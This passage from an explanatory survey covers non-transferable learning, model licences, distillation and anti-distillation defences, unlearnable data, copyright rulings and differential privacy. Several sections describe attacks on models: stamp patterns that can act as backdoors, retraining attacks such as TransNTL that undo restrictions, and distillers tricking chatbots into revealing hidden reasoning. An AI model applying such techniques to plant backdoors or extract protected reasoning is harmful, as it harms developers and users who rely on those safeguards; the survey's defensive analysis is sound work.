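For applicability authorization, Wang and colleagues also require a stamp on the data, a faint pattern made by adding a fixed amount of red to every pixel in an even row or an even column. The source domain consists of stamped source images. The auxiliary domain contains the same images without the stamp, plus the artificial neighbours with and without it. The model therefore works well only on the right kind of image with the stamp. A model trained on stamped MNIST correctly classified 98.5% of stamped MNIST digits and averaged 13.0% accuracy on everything else, including MNIST without the stamp.

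The largest leak on digits was 42.7%, when a model trained on stamped MNIST-M was tested on stamped MNIST. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on new backgrounds, so the two datasets are similar. The stamp is also easy to copy. Wang and colleagues left the design of an unforgeable stamp to later work. Until one exists, the stamp is effectively another key, which someone with the right kind of data could add to their own images.

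Ownership verification reverses this arrangement. The owner makes stamped images the auxiliary domain, so the model works normally except on images with the secret stamp. An ordinary MNIST classifier scored 99.5% both with and without the stamp, while the NTL version scored 10.2% with it and 98.9% without it. An owner can therefore send stamped images to a suspected copy and see whether it fails, without inspecting the weights. Wang and colleagues tried six ways of removing this evidence, most of which retrain the model on up to 30% of the original data. Accuracy on stamped images never rose above 16.3%. Deleting 70% of the weights didn't remove the evidence either, and it reduced the house-number model's accuracy on unstamped images from 89.0% to 56.7%.

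A hidden pattern that makes a model fail is also what security researchers call a backdoor. Wang and colleagues warn that a malicious seller could use their method to plant one.

### NTLBench

Hong and colleagues built NTLBench to test such methods under the same conditions. It supports five methods, nine datasets with more than 116 pairs of domains, five families of network and 15 attacks. The methods are the original NTL; CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain, two later variants; H-NTL, which trains the model to respond to an image's style instead of its content in the restricted domain; and SOPHON, a form of non-fine-tunable learning that simulates an attacker's retraining. The published results cover much less than the full design, using only one older network, VGG-13, and small images of 64 by 64 pixels. For each dataset, Hong and colleagues paired up the domains, trained models with each method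 for up to 50 rounds and averaged the results over the pairs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: source / restricted accuracy (%) | NTL: source / restricted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7 / 56.0 | 95.6 / 12.2 |
| CIFAR & STL (small photographs) | 88.2 / 65.7 | 83.9 / 9.9 |
| VisDA (objects) | 86.8 / 37.7 | 82.0 / 10.9 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 79.9 / 56.9 | 78.0 / 27.1 |
| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 66.4 / 36.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 |
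| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 45.6 / 9.9 | 7.6 / 1.4 |

On Digits, NTL does what an owner would want, lowering source accuracy by only about two points while removing most of the accuracy elsewhere. It does worse on harder images. On Office-Home it barely restricts anything, and on DomainNet it cuts source accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6%. The restriction on DomainNet isn't worth that loss, because the ordinary classifier was right only 9.9% of the time in the restricted domain, and NTL lowers that by 8.5 points. The other methods vary a lot on DomainNet. H-NTL kept 33.3% accuracy in the source domain, while CUPI-domain kept 0.8%.

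The benchmark's overall score partly hides this. It averages source accuracy with 100% minus restricted accuracy, so a model that is useless everywhere scores about 50. On DomainNet, NTL scores 53.1 and H-NTL 65.6, both below the 67.9 of an ordinary, unrestricted classifier. A more modern network might do better, since even ordinary training gave poor results here. But a medical or commercial task is more likely to resemble DomainNet than handwritten digits.

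A little further training also restores much of the lost accuracy. With a tenth of the training images, the best attack on each method raised restricted accuracy from 10–25% to 53–73%. The attacks ran only on CIFAR & STL, where an ordinary classifier reaches 65.7%. The table gives the most successful result for each kind of data an attacker might have.

| Method | Restricted accuracy before attack (%) | After retraining on source images (%) | After retraining on labelled restricted images (%) | After retraining on unlabelled restricted images (%) |
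|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 61.0 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 43.6 |

Attacks that retrain the model on source images are the most serious problem for applicability authorization, because a licensed customer has plenty of those images. Plain retraining on them hardly restored the restricted ability, except against SOPHON. But restricted models also do badly on slightly altered source images, and TransNTL, an attack that worked against every method, exploits this side effect. It trains the model to give the same answers on altered images as on clean ones, which also restores its ability in the restricted domain. Source accuracy fell by less than four points for four of the methods and rose for SOPHON. A faint ownership stamp is also a slight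 alteration of a source image, so TransNTL would probably weaken that evidence of ownership too, although the published tables don't cover this.

The unlabelled column matters because people who want to use a model on their own data nearly always have that data, though it may be unlabelled. Wang and colleagues expected NTL to withstand methods that adapt a model without source data or labels. One such method, PLUE, raised an NTL model's accuracy on restricted data from 9.9% to 52.8% and left its accuracy on source data at 71.5%.

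The labelled column is harder to interpret. Some attacks there ruined the model for its original purpose, which wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the restricted use. The published tables also don't include a network trained from scratch on the same labelled images, so it isn't clear how much of SOPHON's 72.9% comes from its weights and how much the attacker could have got from that data alone.

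All these attacks require access to the model's weights. An owner who keeps the model on its own server is safe from them, but can also screen what customers send, and so has less need for NTL. Screening would be fairly easy for X-rays, because a network can reliably tell one hospital's scans from another's. NTL is therefore most useful when customers run the model themselves and are unlikely to retrain it. Even then, it blocks unlicensed use by giving wrong answers without warning, which is dangerous in a hospital.

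### Deciding at run time

Some researchers limit language models at the time of use, so that the limits can differ between users. Non-transferable weights apply the same limit to everyone, but a company's assistant may need to draw on payroll data for one employee and not for another. *No More, No Less* (2026) proposes "least-privilege" language models, in which a controller restricts the computations available inside the network for each user. The controller leaves the weights unchanged, and an administrator can reverse the limit. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) instead trains a model to check whether a user has permission before it answers. The trained model refused more unauthorized requests, including under three kinds of attack, and still did its tasks well. Both approaches leave the knowledge in the weights, and someone with a copy of the model could switch off the controller or try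 to train the permission check away. They are therefore better suited to a company that runs the model for its users.

*Catch-Only-One* (2025) reverses the problem and protects data so that only one model can use it. Suppose the first layer of the authorized model multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W$. The data's owner adds a change $\delta$ along directions that $W$ almost ignores, so that

$$W(x+\delta)=Wx+W\delta\approx Wx$$

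Adding $\delta$ barely affects the authorized model, because that model's matrix maps $\delta$ to nearly zero. Other models perform worse, because their matrices generally do not cancel it. A hospital could add $\delta$ to scans before sending them to a contractor, which would make the scans less useful to other companies' classifiers.

### Restrictions in model licences

A contract can restrict the purposes a model is used for, which a training loss cannot do. For example, a chest X-ray doesn't show whether the person running the classifier wants to diagnose a patient or set an insurance premium. For open-weight models, the contract is the licence distributed with the weights.

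Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are an early attempt to put such limits in writing. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines them by their restrictions on how people may use the model. "OpenRAIL" versions otherwise allow free use and sharing. According to the RAIL Initiative, the first OpenRAIL licence for a model accompanied BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The licence bars users from, among other things, predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses* explains that anyone who builds on an OpenRAIL model must impose at least the same restrictions on the next user. The main argument for such clauses, according to an OECD catalogue entry on the licence, is that they give the licensor grounds to act when it discovers misuse.

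These licences spread quickly. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the share of model licences with behavioural-use clauses rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. Large developers contributed to this growth by writing their own versions.

Meta's terms for Llama 4 are among the most detailed. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids using the model for weapons, malware, fraud, military purposes, unlicensed medical or legal practice, or running critical infrastructure. Users may not infer private facts about people without a legal right to do so. They also may not remove safety measures, as the Financial Times did with a Meta model in less than ten minutes. Companies based in the European Union get no licence for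 the multimodal versions, and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a licence.

Google took a similar approach with its Gemma models up to the third generation. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on April 1, 2026, require anyone who distributes a model to pass on Google's list of prohibited uses. They also cover models trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it. Google can terminate the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do this to a file on a private computer.

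In 2026 both companies dropped such rules for new open models. The day after that last revision, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the freedom from "prescriptive terms of service" as an advantage for developers. On August 10, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the same licence, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced. Competition probably explains much of the change. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability now that good alternatives existed. Saini's *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) describes Muse Glimmer as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals.

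Many of those rivals use standard licences too. Among the leading Chinese open-weight models released in July 2025, Willison found a custom licence only on Moonshot's Kimi K2. The Qwen models came under Apache 2.0 and Z.ai's under MIT. Moonshot's custom terms mostly protect its revenue. The only rule on conduct in its July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 is that users must obey the law. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Willison notes that the French company Mistral similarly barred companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from using its coding model Devstral 2 under the free licence in December 2025.

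Commercial conditions are much easier to enforce than rules about conduct. A cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise the service, and it has money and a legal department. The newsletter Interconnected reports that American companies are signing Moonshot's agreements. A fraudster using a downloaded copy of Llama does not advertise, and is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. Many of the forbidden uses are already crimes, so forbidding them in a licence gives the developer a legal claim but adds little deterrence. Licences are better at deterring legal uses that a developer dislikes, because these often involve companies that read the terms. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), advises companies to check the licence before they deploy an open-weight model, and again if their product changes.

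Licence terms can also fail to reach the people who use a model. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites a February 2026 audit by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues of Hugging Face models labelled "permissive", meaning that their licences ask for little more than credit. Of these models, 95.8% lacked the licence text, and the credit reached the final application in only 5.75% of cases. People who fail to pass on a simple credit are unlikely to pass on two pages of forbidden uses. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, also blames the unfamiliar terms and unclear drafting of custom licences for legal risks that standard open-source licences don't carry.

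The developer also has the right to waive its own rules, as any licensor does. TechRadar reported that Meta began offering Llama to American defence agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin, while its policy forbade military use. People who rely on the ban for protection but are not parties to the licence have no say in such exceptions.

No technical check enforces these terms. *Open-Weight Licenses Are a Compliance Minefield Your Team Hasn't Mapped* (2026) points out that the software that loads a model runs it whether or not the user has complied. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, but someone has to notice them first. An ownership stamp that survived retraining could help a developer show that a suspicious service runs on its model, but the developer would need the service's records to find out what customers were doing with the answers. A person running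 the model at home has no reason to keep such records.

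## Protecting models and creative works from being copied

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers instead of trusting customers to obey a licence, but a rival can still train a new model on the answers those customers receive. Writers and artists face much the same problem, because they have to show people their work to earn a living from it, and anyone who can see the work can add it to a training set. Developers, writers and artists all want people to use what they make without anyone training a model on it.

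### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, explains that the student traditionally learned from the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs, not just from the correct answer. A common loss for this is

$$L=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree on everything.

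Suppose the teacher assigns a photograph probabilities of 70% for "cat", 25% for "lynx" and 5% for "truck". One student assigns 50%, 40% and 10%, and another assigns 50%, 10% and 40%. Training only on the label "cat" would give both students the same loss, because both assign "cat" 50%. The distillation loss is 0.08 for the first student and 0.36 for the second, so distillation also trains the second student to rate this cat as more like a lynx than a truck.

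Commercial chatbots mostly return text without the full probabilities. A rival can still train a student to predict that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$L=-\sum_t \log q(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's reply. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, except that another model wrote the text. LawAI adds that developers also use strong models to grade a weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the student then learns from the grades.

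Customers pay for answers that are correct, clear and complete, and the same qualities make those answers good training text for rivals. A developer that made its answers worse would hurt both groups. To hurt only its rivals, it needs to use some difference between them and its customers.

### Making answers harder to learn from

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) exploits the fact that a model can word its reasoning in many ways. Some wordings may be much worse for a student to train on than others, although a reader would hardly notice. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities $p(y)$. The method shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student:

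$$p'(y)\ \propto\ p(y)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(y)},\qquad \Delta(y)\approx\frac{\log q_{\theta+\varepsilon g}(y)-\log q_{\theta}(y)}{\varepsilon}$$

The developer doesn't have the rival's student, so it uses a small model of its own, with weights $\theta$, as a stand-in. The vector $g$ is the direction of change in those weights that most quickly makes the stand-in worse at useful tasks, such as maths problems, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of a small step in that direction. If this step raises the probability the stand-in gives a token, then training on that token moves a student partly in the same direction.

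If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their $\Delta$ values are 0 and 1, then setting $\lambda=1$ raises the second token's probability from 40% to 64%. A token that the teacher almost never uses stays rare, which keeps the text readable. Raising $\lambda$ damages the student more, but it also pushes the teacher towards tokens to which it normally gives low probability, so customers eventually get worse answers. A rival could have a third model rewrite the text before training on it, which might remove some of the effect.

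The simpler defence is to hide the reasoning. Current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic calls these transcripts the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A student model learns little from an answer such as "17", but the reasoning behind it may contain hundreds of useful steps. Most customers need only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

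Distillers then try to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* describes attackers who asked Claude to repeat its reasoning character by character, and one laboratory that tested 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. OpenAI disrupted a similar campaign that began in July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators got the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking any encryption.

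OpenAI has since made such tricks much less successful, at least in its own tests. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

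How much hiding the reasoning slows a rival down is less clear. OpenAI trained two copies of one student on a teacher's coding and defensive security work. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what users see, including summaries of it. After this first stage, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OKDiario reports that after further training by reinforcement learning, that copy stayed ahead only with the largest computing budget tested and fell behind with smaller ones. OpenAI still concludes that hiding reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The results suggest that the effect is modest for a rival that can afford the second stage, as the large Chinese developers can.

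### Finding the accounts

A distiller also behaves differently from a customer, even when no single request looks suspicious. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

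The pattern across accounts was easier to spot. Anthropic found shared payment methods, synchronized timing and near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer in some prompts and used it as a grader in others. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

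Anthropic's later figures were far larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. Moonshot also secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. Better detection may explain part of the increase, so the figures don't show how fast distillation grew.

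In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports more precisely that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks extraction attempts, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to CNN Chile, it also stopped new accounts from editing earlier context in a conversation and began charging for some blocked requests.

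The reduction is probably real, but it covers less than the headline figure implies, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects and a rival can still train on ordinary answers. Anthropic expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and admits that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences. Distillers can also use other models. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model.

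The dispute has become diplomatic. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that it is standard. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models, as LawAI recounts. But the US complaint is about distillation without permission and through false accounts, which that defence doesn't address.

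### Whether copies lose the safeguards

American developers argue that distillation is dangerous as well as unfair. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that distillation can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. This is plausible because distillers mostly want answers to requests that the teacher accepts, so their training data contain few refusals, and the filters on the teacher's servers don't apply to the student. A student that learns to find software flaws from harmless examples may then generalize that skill to exploiting them, without most of the original company's restrictions.

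The student's developer can add its own safeguards, so not every copy is unsafe. Anthropic's main example is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. A US government centre assessed it as the open-weight model with the greatest hacking ability so far, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass. However, Anthropic is a competitor, and open models from Google and Meta also lose their safeguards within minutes. The weak safeguards therefore have more to do with open weights than with distillation. Distillation gives a rival capabilities perhaps months earlier than it would otherwise have had them.

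Sources disagree about how much distillation adds. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the DeepSeek traffic Anthropic reported in February was too small to matter much for DeepSeek's next model, though it notes that Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly. Infobae reports 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times the February total, so the argument about DeepSeek's traffic is out of date. Reuters quotes an American official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

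The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that China's military and security services use DeepSeek's models. This is a reason to worry about Chinese capabilities, but it does little to support the argument about safeguards, because an army that runs its own copy of a model can remove any safeguards.

In testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, recommended measures such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse, which also help against other threats. She also warned that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. Hidden reasoning could become an example, since outside researchers may want to read it to check how a model reaches its decisions.

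### Whether the law protects a model's answers

Copyright offers little protection against distillation. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, explains that copyright protects works by human authors, and that most copyright offices don't consider a model's output to be such a work. An American appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. If nobody owns the copyright in an answer, training on that answer doesn't infringe it. A customer who shapes an output heavily might have a claim to copyright, but the developer normally wouldn't.

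Karim also argues that distillation copies what a model does, and that copyright doesn't cover systems or methods of operation. He compares the distiller to a student who takes careful notes at a professor's public lectures and later teaches a shorter course. The comparison is inexact because the distiller gained access through thousands of accounts under false names.

Developers' better arguments against distillers come from the distillers' use of false names. Variant's *License to Distill* notes that Anthropic's report in effect treats distillation by a competitor as illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, so a distiller with an account breaches a contract. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, who may be resellers abroad with invented identities. Trade-secret law may help with hidden reasoning, because it protects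 information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It is much harder to argue that an answer sent to millions of customers is a secret.

### Changing a work so that models learn less from it

Writers and artists usually own the copyright in their work, but copyright protects particular works and generally not a style. A survey by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, still counts both style mimicry and near-duplicates among the harms to owners. *Catch-Only-One* notes that a few paintings can be enough to copy an artist's style. Some researchers therefore alter works before publication so that models learn little from them, and call the altered works unlearnable examples.

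The basic method adds a faint change $\delta$ to each training image $x$ with label $y$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The artist's side also minimizes the loss, even though the aim is a bad model, because a model learns by correcting its errors. If every picture of a cat carries the same faint pattern, the model can get the right answer from the pattern and learns little about what cats look like. It then fails on ordinary photographs, which lack the pattern. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change too small for people to notice.

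Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, extended this idea to models that answer questions about images. If only the image is protected, the model can still learn from the text. Their method, MMGuard, adds a faint pattern to the image and a few trigger words to the text, and trains both to draw the model's attention away from the real content.

When the owner knew which model the copier would use, fine-tuning on protected data often improved the model little or not at all. The more realistic tests used five models that the owner had not prepared for, and there the protection usually lowered scores by only about three to eight percentage points. On questions about text in photographs, for instance, Google's Gemma scored 54.5% before fine-tuning, 83.0% after fine-tuning on clean data and 75.5% after fine-tuning on protected data, so the copier still got about three-quarters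 of the benefit.

A copier who suspects protection can also clean the data first. Cleaning both images and text cut the remaining gap to under four points. The protection is also noticeable in text. A panel of three human experts and three language models rated the naturalness of the original text at 2.86 out of 3 and the protected text at about 2.0. Few novelists would accept stray words in their sentences, though a photographer might accept a little noise in a picture.

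These tests measured question answering, so they don't show how well MMGuard would stop an image generator from imitating a painter. With any such protection, the artist also can't update copies that others have already downloaded, so a copier can keep them until a better cleaning method appears.

### Data for one model only

*Catch-Only-One*, which alters data so that only one authorized model can use it, offers much stronger protection in a narrower setting. On ImageNet, the authorized network's accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 80.2%, while four other networks scored 0.1% or less, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. The method also worked on models that answer questions about images, where the authorized model stayed at about 73% and an unauthorized one fell from 78.8% to 18.3%.

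Other models could not easily learn to classify the altered images. The researchers gave attackers correctly labelled examples, altered by the same method, and let them retrain five networks. Accuracy stayed between 10% and 12%, close to chance for a task with ten categories. This is a good result, but each network was trained for only three passes through the data, and a determined company would train for longer.

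Ordinary file handling can also make an authorized model less accurate. Saving the altered images as compressed JPEG files reduced one model's accuracy from about 99% to 68.4%.

The main limit is that people can't read the altered data either. An illustrator can't display such a picture on a website, so the method can't protect published work. It is better suited to private sales, such as a news archive licensing its photographs to one AI company. The archive would need access to part of that company's model to alter the photographs, and the model would have to stay private, because anyone with a copy of it could use the photographs too.

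### What courts have held about training and memorized works

Since technical protection for published work is weak, authors have mostly gone to court. Four rulings from 2025 differed, partly because the owners made different complaints.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. He found the use highly transformative and compared the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. But he held that fair use did not cover the pirated books Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* puts the number of pirated books at more than seven million. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion that September, before any appeals court had reviewed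 the fair-use ruling. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude's answers reproduced their books, so the ruling doesn't settle whether such copying would be legal.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. But he took a less favorable view of training than Alsup, writing that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances because large numbers of machine-written works could damage the market for the originals.

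Memorized works were the central issue in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this counted as copying. The German exception for text and data mining didn't cover this copying, because it allows copies for analysis, not lasting storage of a work in a model. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

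The High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* a week earlier. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge disagreed because the weights did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about its watermark appearing in some generated images. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

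The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce particular lyrics, while the London court accepted that the weights stored no photographs. The rulings still give developers different reasons to restrict a model. If the London approach stands, a developer that has kept copies out of the weights can focus on the model's outputs. Under the Munich approach, a filter that blocks song lyrics isn't enough, because the copy remains in the weights. The developer would have to stop the model from memorizing the lyrics or remove them afterwards, which would limit a capability and not just a disposition.

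### The charge of double standards

Many authors find it hard to sympathize with AI companies that complain of copying. Computer Weekly compares the companies' complaints about distillation with the claims against them, which include a $3 billion suit by music publishers against Anthropic and 12 copyright cases against OpenAI that a US judicial panel combined in 2025. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their use of other people's work differed from what the Chinese companies had done, but none replied before publication.

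Anthropic defended its training to the US Copyright Office in 2023, arguing that training analyses statistical relationships between words and concepts, serves no expressive purpose and doesn't prevent the sale of the original works. It also argued, in a case brought by music publishers, that no developer could license enough text to train a model like Claude "at any price".

A distiller could use the first argument too. A student model also learns statistical relationships from text, and Karim's attentive student is much like Alsup's schoolchildren. The effect on the market distinguishes the two cases better, because a distilled chatbot competes directly with the original, while a chatbot trained on a novel doesn't usually replace that novel. But Chhabria's worry about a flood of machine-written books weakens this distinction, especially for romances and travel guides, whose readers may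 accept a substitute.

Developers can also object that distillers got the data by using false accounts and breaking terms of service, which is worse than reading a public website. But American companies have taken shortcuts too, as Anthropic did with its pirated library. The terms also reflect developers' greater bargaining power. A company that sells answers through accounts can make every customer promise not to train a rival model on them, while a novelist has no practical way to ask the same of people who buy the book in a shop.

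## Privacy risks from what models remember and infer

A model that can reproduce song lyrics from its training data may also be able to reproduce someone's phone number. Nobody can work out a phone number from other people's phone numbers, so a model that reliably gives the right one must have stored it. This memorization is a failure to generalize, because what the model learned from that record doesn't help it with any other. Attribute inference, which means working out facts about a person that the input doesn't state, is successful generalization. A model that has learned which cities have which traffic rules can guess where a stranger lives from a complaint about a junction, even if its training data contained nothing the stranger wrote.

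The problem is memorization if a model would not reveal a fact about a person had its developer left that person's data out of training. The developer can reduce memorization by changing the data or the training. If the model would reveal the fact anyway, the problem is inference, and deleting the person's data won't help.

Researchers have mostly worked on the first problem. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or direct leaks of chats. Less than 8% dealt with inference, leaks by AI agents or the gathering of scattered public facts.

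### What models remember

Researchers test for memorization with two kinds of attack. In extraction, they try to make a model output a training record. In membership inference, they try only to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, but even that can reveal private information. If a clinic trains a model only on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who learns that a man's record was used also learns that he has HIV.

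*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that membership inference attacks on individual pretraining texts do no better than guessing in rigorous tests. Some earlier attacks seemed to work because researchers compared training texts with newer ones, so an attack could succeed by detecting a text's age. Membership is hard to detect because developers usually train on each text only once, and a single text has little influence among billions.

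Fine-tuning data are much more exposed than pretraining data. The datasets are smaller and more likely to contain customer or company records, and developers often train on them several times. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on patient notes therefore has more reason to worry than a blogger whose posts were in a web crawl.

The blogger still faces some risk, though. Du and colleagues describe newer attacks that combine weak signals from many sentences and can reliably detect whether a whole document was in the training data. Extraction attacks have also recovered names, addresses and phone numbers from pretrained models, and a low average rate of leakage doesn't protect the people whose details are recovered. Removing duplicates from the training data is a fairly simple precaution, and Staufer (2025) reports in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that it significantly reduces memorization.

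### Limiting the effect of any one record

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a result. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition, which requires that

$$P[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

Here $M$ is a randomized procedure, such as a training algorithm, $D$ and $D'$ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and $S$ is any set of possible results. The number $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy loss. If it is 0, each result is as likely with the record as without it, so nobody can learn anything about the record from the result, but the model can't learn anything from the record either. To train a model this way, developers usually limit how much each example can affect each weight update and then add random noise.

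Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a hospital used a certain patient's record to train a model. The odds are 1 to 99. With $\varepsilon = 1$, no result can be more than $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely with the record as without it. Whatever the observer finds by examining the model, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 99:

$$P(\text{used}\mid\text{model})\ \le\ \frac{e\times 0.01}{e\times 0.01+0.99}\approx 2.7\%$$

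The limit would be 1.1% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 97% with $\varepsilon = 8$, which would hardly protect anyone. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ between about 0.001 and 1 as a rule of thumb in *Differential Privacy* (2018). A company that advertises differential privacy without stating its $\varepsilon$ therefore promises very little.

Privacy loss also accumulates. Nissim and colleagues imagine a professor who writes in March that 202 of a university's 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000. In April, a colleague writes that 201 of 3,004 do. Anyone who knows which student left in between can compare the two counts and work out that the student's family earns over $350,000. Adding random noise to both counts would hide this. But two analyses with $\varepsilon = 1$ each can have a combined loss of 2, which raises the limit for the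 hospital patient from 2.7% to 6.9%. A developer adds to the loss each time it retrains a model on the same records and releases it.

For language models, it is often unclear what counts as one record. If the developer protects each document separately and someone's address appears in ten documents, the factor for that address is $e^{10\varepsilon}$, or about 22,000 when $\varepsilon = 1$. The guarantee is much more useful for a hospital with one file per patient than for web text, where people copy facts across pages.

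Du and colleagues report that fine-tuning language models with differential privacy may make them less useful at reasonable levels of protection.

### Why the same guarantee limits overfitting

A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data from the same source. Differential privacy limits this as well. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then on average

$$\big|\text{training loss}-\text{loss on new data}\big|\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}-1$$

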